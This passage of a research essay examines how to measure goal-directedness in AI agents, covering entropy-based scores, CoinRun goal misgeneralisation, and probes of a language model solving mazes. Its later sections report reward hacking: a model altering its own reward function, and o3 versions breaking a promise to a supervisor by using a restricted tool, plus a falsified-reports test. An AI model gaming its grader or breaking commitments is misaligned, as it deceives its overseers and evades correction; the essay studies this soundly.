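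π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) = e<sup>βU(d, s)</sup> / Σ<sub>d′</sub> e<sup>βU(d′, s)</sup>

where the sum runs over all the available moves. The number β sets the model's competence. At β = 0 it moves at random, at large positive values it nearly always makes the best move, and at large negative values it nearly always makes the worst. The score is then

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ln π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

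Here π is the real mouse's policy, E<sub>π</sub> is the average over its runs, and n is the number of available moves, which is 2. We find the β that gives the highest average log-probability to the moves the mouse made, then subtract the log-probability a coin toss would give them. For a task with several decisions, the score is a sum over all of them.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model also does so 80 per cent of the time. That requires β = ln 2, because e<sup>β</sup> is then 2, e<sup>−β</sup> is ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500. The coin toss gets ln ½ = −0.693. The difference is 0.193. The same steps give the other scores:

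| Runs in which the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Average log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0 | 0.693 |
| 80% | ln 2 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20% | −ln 2 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0 | 0.693 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores only 28 per cent of the maximum, but the evidence accumulates over repeated runs. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 80 runs out of 100, the record is e<sup>19.3</sup> times as probable under the model with the goal as under coin tossing, a factor of more than 200 million.

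The lower half of the table reflects the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. A mouse that avoids the cheese in every run scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be negative for agents that do worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned.

The method adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which was then the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). Plugging a utility function directly into the older technique makes the result depend on the function's units. With U at +1 and −1, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse is −0.13. With U at +2 and −2, it is −0.018, so the mouse seems to pursue the second function more strongly.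 But the two functions express the same preference, because doubling U only changes the units, unlike giving the mouse better cheese. MacDermott and colleagues remove the problem by searching over β, since doubling U and halving β leaves the model mouse unchanged.

They also proved that an agent always scores zero for an outcome it cannot influence. But the highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable. For example, a perfect mouse that makes two such choices in a row can reach 1.386.

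### When nobody knows the objective

Often there is no candidate objective to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. The researcher then chooses a set of possible utility functions, computes the score for each and takes the highest. Suppose we suspect only that the mouse cares about the cheese in some way. Because the units of utility don't matter, the set contains just three possibilities: the mouse prefers the cheese, avoids it or is indifferent to it.

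The score depends heavily on which outcomes the functions may refer to. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 if the functions refer only to getting the cheese, and 0.693 if they refer to which square it ends up in. If the functions may refer to the agent's own actions, as in Shah's construction, every agent that never randomises gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. A researcher can also get a misleadingly low score by leaving out the one outcome that the agent cares about.

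The experimenters tried both versions of the score on Cliff World, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30 per cent of moves, wind carries it an extra square up. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. An agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 for this reward. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best agent's score fell to 18.9, because many more policies do well at the easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it.

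The search over unknown utility functions gave the agent with the larger goal a score of 35.4, nearly twice its score for the reward it was maximising. The agent always headed for the nearest of the four squares, so a function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted its path better. But that function is wrong about what the agent was built to do, and anyone who inferred the agent's purpose from it would conclude that the further squares were not part of its goal. Starting the agent closer to those squares would expose the mistake.

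One of their theorems describes a similar ambiguity. Suppose the mouse can influence whether it gets the cheese only through the square it ends up in. Then its behaviour must score at least as high for being directed towards certain squares as for being directed towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent with a distant goal will reveal itself by pursuing nearer ones. But it also means a high score for a nearby outcome does not show that the agent wants that outcome for its own sake.

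### Changing what a move does

The score describes how the mouse behaves under one set of conditions. Kenton and colleagues proposed a test that changes those conditions. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its choices.

In their version of the example, the mouse is standing on ice and has to choose a side without seeing the cheese. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. A mouse that wants the cheese should choose right, but a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will also choose right.

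To tell them apart, the experimenter can put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the opposite side three times out of four. Either change alone makes left the better choice, at 0.70, but both together make right the better choice again. Given enough runs to learn about each change, the mouse that wants the cheese should switch to the left after either change alone and keep going right after both together. The mouse with the habit goes right throughout. The double change also identifies a mouse that switches sides whenever anything is different.

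Kenton and colleagues compare this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They do not consider the rock an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Nor do they count a thermostat, because it would not adapt if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. However, its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass the test. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts if actions start to have different effects, but the finished policy, whose weights are fixed, generally does not.

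This last verdict is less clear for agents built on language models. Their weights don't change during a task either, but their prompts grow with every step. A coding agent can read an error message, learn that a command now works differently, and choose another. So whether it passes the test may depend on whether we count only the weights as the policy or also include everything the agent has read so far in the run.

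MacDermott and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later criticised the test. It requires someone to decide which features of the situation count as changeable mechanisms, and the same mouse may or may not count as an agent depending on how that person labels them in the diagram. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and they considered it too theoretical to apply in practice. But they acknowledged that their own score has weaknesses in areas where the older test is strong. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend the rest of the run in different places, and a utility function that predicts behaviour well in one set of conditions may fail in another.

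The adaptation test does little to settle the dispute between objectives and situated purposes. A mouse that fails it is following a habit, which counts against both explanations. Passing shows that the mouse responds to the consequences of its moves, which it would do whether it had wanted cheese all its life or only started wanting it on entering the room.

### Does the score describe the mouse or the model?

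In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be an objective measure. In their view, it shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They support this with variations on the mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting it, and walking about at random looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would be directed towards anything outside its influence. But the formula gives a score of zero when the agent's moves make no difference to U, which does not support that conclusion. They acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that when zero is also the highest score available, all behaviours are equally goal-directed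 towards the cheese. It seems more natural to read the zero as an absence of evidence, because a mouse searching an empty room may want cheese very much even though its success rate there cannot show it.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow? If every run uses cheddar, a function that rewards cheddar gets the same score as one that rewards any cheese. The experimenter can distinguish those two by offering brie, and any other pair with a similar test, but there will always be other descriptions that fit the runs so far equally well.

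Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both mice want the same cheese and move at the same moment, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The diagrams used to calculate the score assume a single agent in surroundings that have no aims of their own. Methods that drop this assumption exist, but their computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then used another program to identify which task each network had learned from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the program may have been a poor method for reading weights.

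The Cliff World results support their position better than their own examples do. The agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 for the true reward, while an agent that followed the same policy but moved at random 10 per cent of the time scored only 2.4. The likely reason is that the model assumes serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, whereas the real agent moved at random just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. To allow for a few disastrous steps, the model has to raise the probability of mistakes everywhere. The reward the agent was built to pursue had not changed, and a model with the right kind of mistakes would have fitted far better, so most of the drop probably comes from the model.

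MacDermott and colleagues could accept that their measure depends on researchers' choices but deny that this weakens it much. Two researchers who agree on the variables, the runs and the model of mistakes will both calculate 0.193 for the 80 per cent mouse, and they can check whether the model also predicts the next hundred runs. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions up front and use the measures only in suitable settings. They also describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that removes one source of confusion by first measuring what an agent is able to do and then how much of that ability it uses for the task. This method would distinguish a mouse that cannot smell well from one that is not hungry, even if both reached the cheese in 80 per cent of runs.

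If researchers accept this reply, they can still compare two objectives, both stated in advance, by how well they predict the same new runs, which is what they need to do in a dispute about a particular agent. But they can no longer treat the score as the amount of something inside the mouse called goal-directedness.

### Writing the circumstances into the objective

Now suppose the mouse goes to the cheese when the room is quiet and away from it when a bell rings, and the bell rings in half the runs. This mouse gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for U. Someone who explains behaviour by situated purposes would say that the bell changes what the mouse is trying to do. A defender of objectives can answer that U left out the bell, and propose a new function that gives +1 for cheese in a quiet room or no cheese when the bell rings, and −1 otherwise. The mouse maximises this function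 in every run and scores 0.693.

MacDermott and colleagues recommend this treatment for agents that take instructions. They point out that we can fully appreciate such an agent's goal-directedness only if the utility function refers to the instruction as well as the result.

A sufficiently detailed utility function can represent any situated purpose. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies agents that select their own goals according to their internal state, and notes that we can always redescribe such an agent as performing one fixed task in a larger space of situations. For example, we can treat hunger as part of the surroundings to which an animal responds, rather than as part of the animal. In the same way, a purpose that depends on the instructions, the surroundings and the tools becomes a fixed function of those circumstances and the outcome.

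The problem appears when we try to predict a new run. Suppose we replace the bell with ten signals, each either on or off, which gives 1,024 combinations. If the mouse may either want the cheese or want to avoid it in each combination, there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible utility functions, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. We could watch 100 runs, each with a different combination, and write down what the mouse wanted in each. The resulting function would fit the record perfectly. But the record has no information about the other 924 combinations, so in a new run with a random combination the function would be right only about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

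If only one signal matters, there are just 22 possible rules. The mouse could avoid the cheese when a particular signal is on or when it is off, which gives 20 rules for the ten signals, and the other two are that it always wants the cheese or never does. Each run with a random combination of signals eliminates about half of the wrong rules, so ten runs will nearly always leave only the right one. The function then predicts what the mouse will do in all 1,024 combinations. Both functions contain the circumstances, but only this one is simpler than the record and can predict behaviour in a combination that nobody has tried.

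Gershman sees an advantage in separating the choice of a goal from its pursuit, even though a single larger task could cover both. Once the agent has fixed its goal, it has far fewer situations to consider when looking for a good policy. The drawback is that it may persist with a goal that is no longer promising, as people often do. One could test for this by moving the cheese, in full view of the mouse, from the left end of a long corridor to the right end while the mouse is walking towards it. An agent that recalculates its best move at every step should turn round at once, while one that has settled on reaching the left end may keep walking. A single utility function could still account for the mouse that keeps walking if it depended on which end the mouse had already settled on, but it would then describe an agent that forms a purpose and sticks to it.

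For an agent built on a language model, the circumstances are everything in its prompt, which may be many thousands of words long and hardly ever occurs twice. A function that lists what the agent wants for each prompt would almost never use the same entry again. To predict anything, the function has to be based on a few features of the prompt whose effects are stated beforehand, as in "it wants whatever the latest instruction asks for, unless a tool makes that impossible". If such a rule predicts new runs well, the agent has an objective in the sense used here, and the rule also describes how its situated purposes arise. If nobody can name the relevant features until after reading the run, a utility function can still be written down, but it doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

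## The agent that ran past the coin: a known objective in new conditions

An experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun showed that an agent's training reward can be a wrong guess at its objective, even when the reward expresses exactly what the researchers want. The reward is a natural first guess because researchers have to write it down before they train an agent by reinforcement learning.

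In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't just memorise a route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level, beside the end wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

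Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level. An agent that maximised the training reward would have gone to the coin wherever it was. This one generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward expressed.

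An agent can get many coins without aiming for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. But the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and a crude program that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers thought the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and dead ends could plausibly explain the 3.63-point difference. In one level, the agent ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

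When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. If an agent that only runs right misses about 45 per cent of randomly placed coins, as the crude program did, it would have missed the reward in only about 9 of every 1,000 training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

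But a small amount of variety may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese near the top right corner of a maze still relied on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore looks for useful training levels automatically, concentrating on those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward.

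### Why the reward did not settle the behaviour

Several goals would have produced the same behaviour in the training levels, and they come apart only when something changes:

| Possible goal | Coin at the end wall | Coin elsewhere | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
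| Keep going right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Passes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end | Passed through the wall |

The reward the researchers wrote down covers levels with the coin in the middle, but training adjusts the agent only through the rewards it earns in the levels it plays. In those levels all three goals earned 10, so the rewards did not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever goal is easiest to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress.

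Armstrong and colleagues used a program that compared the training levels with unrewarded pictures from 50 levels where the coin had moved. It produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and going to the right. Correct rewards in 100,000 training levels had not distinguished between these goals, but a person could now choose between them by picking one of two pictures. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

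The last column of the table comes from a test that Langosco and colleagues added to check whether the agent was heading for the wall. They let the agent pass through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the network that chose the moves had learned to go right.

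"Keep going right" may not be a goal. Langosco and colleagues say an agent has a goal if some reward explains its path better than a program that isn't aiming at anything. They calculated this only for a small grid, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. The rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" is short, mentions no goal, and predicts the jumping against the wall just as well, which counts against a goal explanation by Bennett's standard.

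On either reading, CoinRun does not support explaining the agent's behaviour by a situated purpose. The agent had no instructions, and it kept running to the right across levels even as its surroundings changed. The training reward was the wrong objective for predicting this behaviour, but another fixed formula predicts it well.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them to find a second object. For each of 276 pairs of objects, they ran 100 mazes containing both and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents' choices were mostly consistent. A single score for each of the 24 objects predicted which of two objects an agent would reach first more often, with 89.73 per cent accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores.

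So these agents had something close to a compact objective, but it wasn't the reward from their latest training. They still preferred features of the first object after the second stage of training, even when those features no longer earned reward. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could also change an agent's preferences considerably. Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. By contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young's simple model of how such preferences develop predicted them well from the agent's whole training history.

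### Does the agent want the reward itself?

An agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself, the number that the training program records. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main goal. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

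Turner points out that in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that produced the CoinRun agent, reward makes some actions more likely, but the agent doesn't need to see the reward or know that it exists. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and picking it up. The press won't strengthen a desire for button presses unless the robot was already acting on thoughts about the button.

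Suppose the robot later finds out what the button does. If it presses the button itself, it will strengthen its habit of pressing buttons and may end up tidying less, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects the agents that get the most reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the training levels, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to do so. CoinRun illustrates his point about features that accompany reward, but it doesn't test whether reward is an agent's goal, because the agent couldn't get the reward without the coin.

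The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the strongest reply in the comments on the essay. He argued that an agent that understands its situation well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the agent that thinks about reward. He also thought human desires were weak evidence, because they probably have sources other than learning from reward.

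His reply depends on training sometimes rewarding something other than doing the task correctly. Suppose an automated grader grades 97 of every 100 training tasks correctly but accepts only a wrong answer on the other 3. An agent that only tries to do the tasks correctly earns 97 rewards, while one that works out what the grader will accept can earn 100. Training can change an agent's behaviour in response to that difference, as it did when 2 per cent of CoinRun levels had randomly placed coins. Defenders of Turner's conclusion answered in the same discussion that an agent might form other goals first and then avoid the experiences that would change them. It could then keep earning slightly less reward than possible without ever learning to seek reward.

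Turner's later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, withdraws his argument that an agent would acquire other goals long before it knew what reward was. Language models have already been trained on text about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still distinguishes wanting reward from cheating on a task. For example, a model that copies the expected answers into its code may be trying to pass the tests by any means, without caring about the number the training program records. As evidence, he cites an experiment by Anthropic in which its model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

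### Language models and their graders

Language models can make the same mistake as the CoinRun agent. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to choose by position. Moving the correct answer to another option reveals that they learned this, just as moving the coin revealed what the CoinRun agent had learned.

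It is harder to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader will behave like one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers gave the two parties opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models told about one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

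In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The test used an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3, saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
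|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

These results favour Christiano's expectation that more training makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks earns reward. The late version usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. But it may have had other reasons to keep a promise, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks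 approval to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related goals plausible.

The experiment is a version of the changed-belief test proposed for the coding agent. A single aim, satisfying the grader, could explain what both copies did. A situated purpose is also still possible. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might think about graders when coding but about pleasing the user in ordinary conversation. They took measurements only on coding tasks, so their results do not show whether the model's aim changes this way.

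### A known goal and a hidden world model

Suppose now that we know an agent's goal exactly. As the mouse and the cheese showed, full prediction also requires its world model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict without seeing that model. They make these assumptions:

- The agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.
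- The observer knows the utility and has enough data to work out how every decision turns out in the original conditions.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in those conditions.

The world model is a set of rules for how each thing depends on others and on hidden factors, so it can also be used to predict what happens in conditions the agent has never met. An agent is weakly predictable in a new condition if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under every world model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one in this way. When there are only two possible decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

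Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at either level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Two world models make these predictions:

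| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usually recovers with | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Recoveries per 100** | | **A 40, B 60** | **A 20, B 80** | **A 80, B 40** |

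Both models fit everything the observer has seen, and both give B as the recommendation for the original patients. With the second drug, the first model still gives B, but the second gives A. Their predictions are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, and differ only for the other three types, whom nobody has observed at that level. More data on the original patients would not help, because the two models make identical predictions about them.

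The same reasoning gives the limits on what the AI might believe. Of every 100 patients, 40 already had blood pressure at level 1. B cured all 40 and A cured 20. Any number of the remaining 60 might recover with either treatment once they take the second drug, so B could cure between 40 and 100 patients, and A between 20 and 80. The AI could therefore expect B to cure anywhere from 40 fewer to 80 more patients per 100 than A, which Bellot and colleagues write as −0.4 to +0.8. Since the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

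To rule out A, the lowest possible result for B has to beat the highest possible result for A. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the general condition is

P<sub>B</sub>(Y = 1, Z = z) > P<sub>A</sub>(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P<sub>A</sub>(Z = z)

Here Y = 1 means recovery, Z is the blood pressure, and z is the level that the second drug produces. The subscript gives the treatment. The left side is the share of all patients who had that level and recovered with B. The right side is the same share for A, plus the share who did not have that level. In the example, the condition would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6.

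Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is exact. Whenever the condition fails, some world model fits all the observations without making A the worse choice. An observer can rule out more choices when the new condition was already common. If B always works at level 1 and A works half the time, the observer can rule out A once more than two-thirds of the original patients are at level 1.

Further theorems show that experience in several environments can narrow the range of possible beliefs. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour they have recorded. In the medical example, even knowing that 90 per cent of the new patients have blood pressure at level 1 is not enough. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes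 its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared just as well had they belonged to a different group.

Their assumptions are strong, and relaxing them usually makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lower limit for B's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. The AI might also pursue its own idea of health instead of the recorded measure. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover by the recorded measure also count as healthy by the AI's standard, the limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's standard relates to the recorded measure, the limit falls to −1, the lowest value possible. This matters because the CoinRun researchers knew the reward perfectly and were still wrong about what the agent would pursue.

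But these limits allow for every world model that fits the observations, however strange. In the first model, neither treatment cures patients of type 5 until they take the second drug, after which B does. A forecaster who considers such a model unlikely can make a sharper prediction, but must base that judgement on something other than the AI's past behaviour. One possible basis is the AI's internal activity, which researchers have used to look for the beliefs of a language model in a maze.

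Hidden beliefs could also explain the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent may have wanted coins but failed to recognise one in the middle of a level. It would then have run past the coin because it was mistaken about the world, and its goal would be the one it was rewarded for.

For the same reason, a surprising decision by the medical AI would not prove that it has a situated purpose. An AI with the second world model would switch from B to A when the second drug arrived, while still trying to help as many patients as possible recover. To detect a change of purpose, an experimenter would have to change something like the wording of the AI's instructions while keeping its beliefs about the treatments the same.

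## A language model in a maze: wrong goal or wrong belief

When an agent takes a wrong turn in a maze, it may have the wrong goal, be mistaken about where things are, or be unable to work out the route. Someone who sees only the moves often can't tell which. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to find out by reading a language model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. An observer of the medical AI had no evidence of this kind.

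The model was GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Each prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square for walls, open space, the agent and the goal. The instruction in the prompt was to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and the model replied with a single move. Each move can be checked exactly against this objective, because A*, a standard search algorithm, finds the shortest routes, and a move counts as right if it lies on one of them.

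The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the agent ten times on each. Wall density ranged from 0 (open floor) to 1 (a maze without loops). The agent made the right move 97.3 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest. It made the right move every time on open floor, but only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes.

Rotating, mirroring or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's success or accuracy. This agent was not following a fixed route or direction, unlike the CoinRun agent, which kept running right wherever the coin was.

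The drop in accuracy in larger mazes is harder to interpret, because it need not mean a weaker goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that behavioural measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness do not separate having a goal from being able to reach it.

### A key that opens nothing

Three further grids contained a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In the second, the researchers removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The third grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

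The 17 per cent counts more against the stated objective than the 67 per cent does. When two routes are equally short, the objective doesn't favour either, so taking the one with the key is not a mistake. But in the grid without a door, fetching the key wasted steps.

We would also need to know how often the agent takes the same route when there is no key on it, since it may prefer to start in that direction. Arghal and colleagues ran a matching grid without the key, but for that grid they report success and accuracy, not the share of runs on each route. The agent succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. With about 100 runs of each, that gap could easily be chance.

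If the key does attract the agent, there are at least three possible reasons. The agent might have a second goal, to own the key. It might have a habit from its training data, since players in games nearly always pick up keys. Or it might have misread the task and believe that it needs the key to reach the goal square.

A misreading is plausible because the prompt explained how keys and doors work, stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and gave an example grid containing both. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that language-model agents make similar mistakes on web pages, where an agent that can't see a button it needs may assume the button exists and try to click it.

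Several changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

- Tell the agent that the grid has no door and that the key is useless. An agent that had misread the task should now ignore the key, but one with a second goal or a habit should not.
- Wall off the direct way to the key and leave a longer way round. An agent that wants the key should go round if the detour is short enough. A habit of stepping towards keys would take it only as far as the wall.
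- Call the key a "pebble" and keep the rules the same. If the agent loses interest, the word was attracting it. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) used a similar change in other grid worlds, and found that models did worse when objects had uninformative names.
- Delete the rules about keys but leave the key in the grid. If the agent stops fetching it, the rules had prompted a situated purpose.

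The agent probably had no strong second goal of collecting the key, because it left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs without a door. *ASPECT* (2026) describes an agent that did learn to want an object, after earning reward for fetching it in a grid world. When that object became a distractor, the agent still fetched it in about 7 of 10 attempts and never fetched the new target.

Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, a label that fits all of these explanations. They published the 100 runs with a key and no door, so anyone can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a door that isn't there.

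### Reading the map

To find out what the agent believed about a grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that guesses a fact about the input from a model's internal activity. They did this in four steps:

1. They gave the model a grid and recorded its activity just before it began to reason. They used the last three tokens of the prompt, which are only markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn. At each layer of the network, the activity for one token is a list of 2,880 numbers.
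2. They paired each recording with the coordinates of one square and a label for what was there: the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or nothing because the square lay outside the grid.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from the activity and the coordinates.
4. On new grids, they ran this probe for every square and put the most probable labels together into a map.

The probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activity, reached 39 per cent at best. Part of the 70 per cent is easy to get because the outermost squares of these grids are walls. In a 7 by 7 grid, 24 of the 49 squares can be labelled correctly from the grid's size alone.

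Finding the agent and the goal is better evidence of a map, because they can be anywhere inside the walls. The probe labelled the true goal square as "goal" in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size, but it gave many nearby squares the same label. According to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, only 7 per cent of the squares it labelled "goal" in the largest grids were correct. Its single best guess of the goal's position was right in 80 per cent of the smallest grids and 20 per cent of the largest, though it was usually close. The probe also missed around 30 per cent of the walls at most grid sizes.

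### Wrong on the grid, right on the map

Suppose the goal is three squares to the agent's right, with nothing in between, and the agent moves up. The objective "reach the goal square in as few steps as possible" predicts a move to the right if the agent knows where the goal is. But if the decoded map puts the goal directly above the agent, the same objective predicts a move up. In that case, we were wrong to assume that the agent knew where the goal was, and its move is consistent with the objective.

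The decoded map is a better defence of the objective than a false belief invented afterwards to explain the move, because the probe was trained on other grids and applied to activity recorded before the move.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the shortest routes on each decoded map, using the probe's best guesses for the agent and the goal, and compared them with the agent's moves. All figures are percentages:

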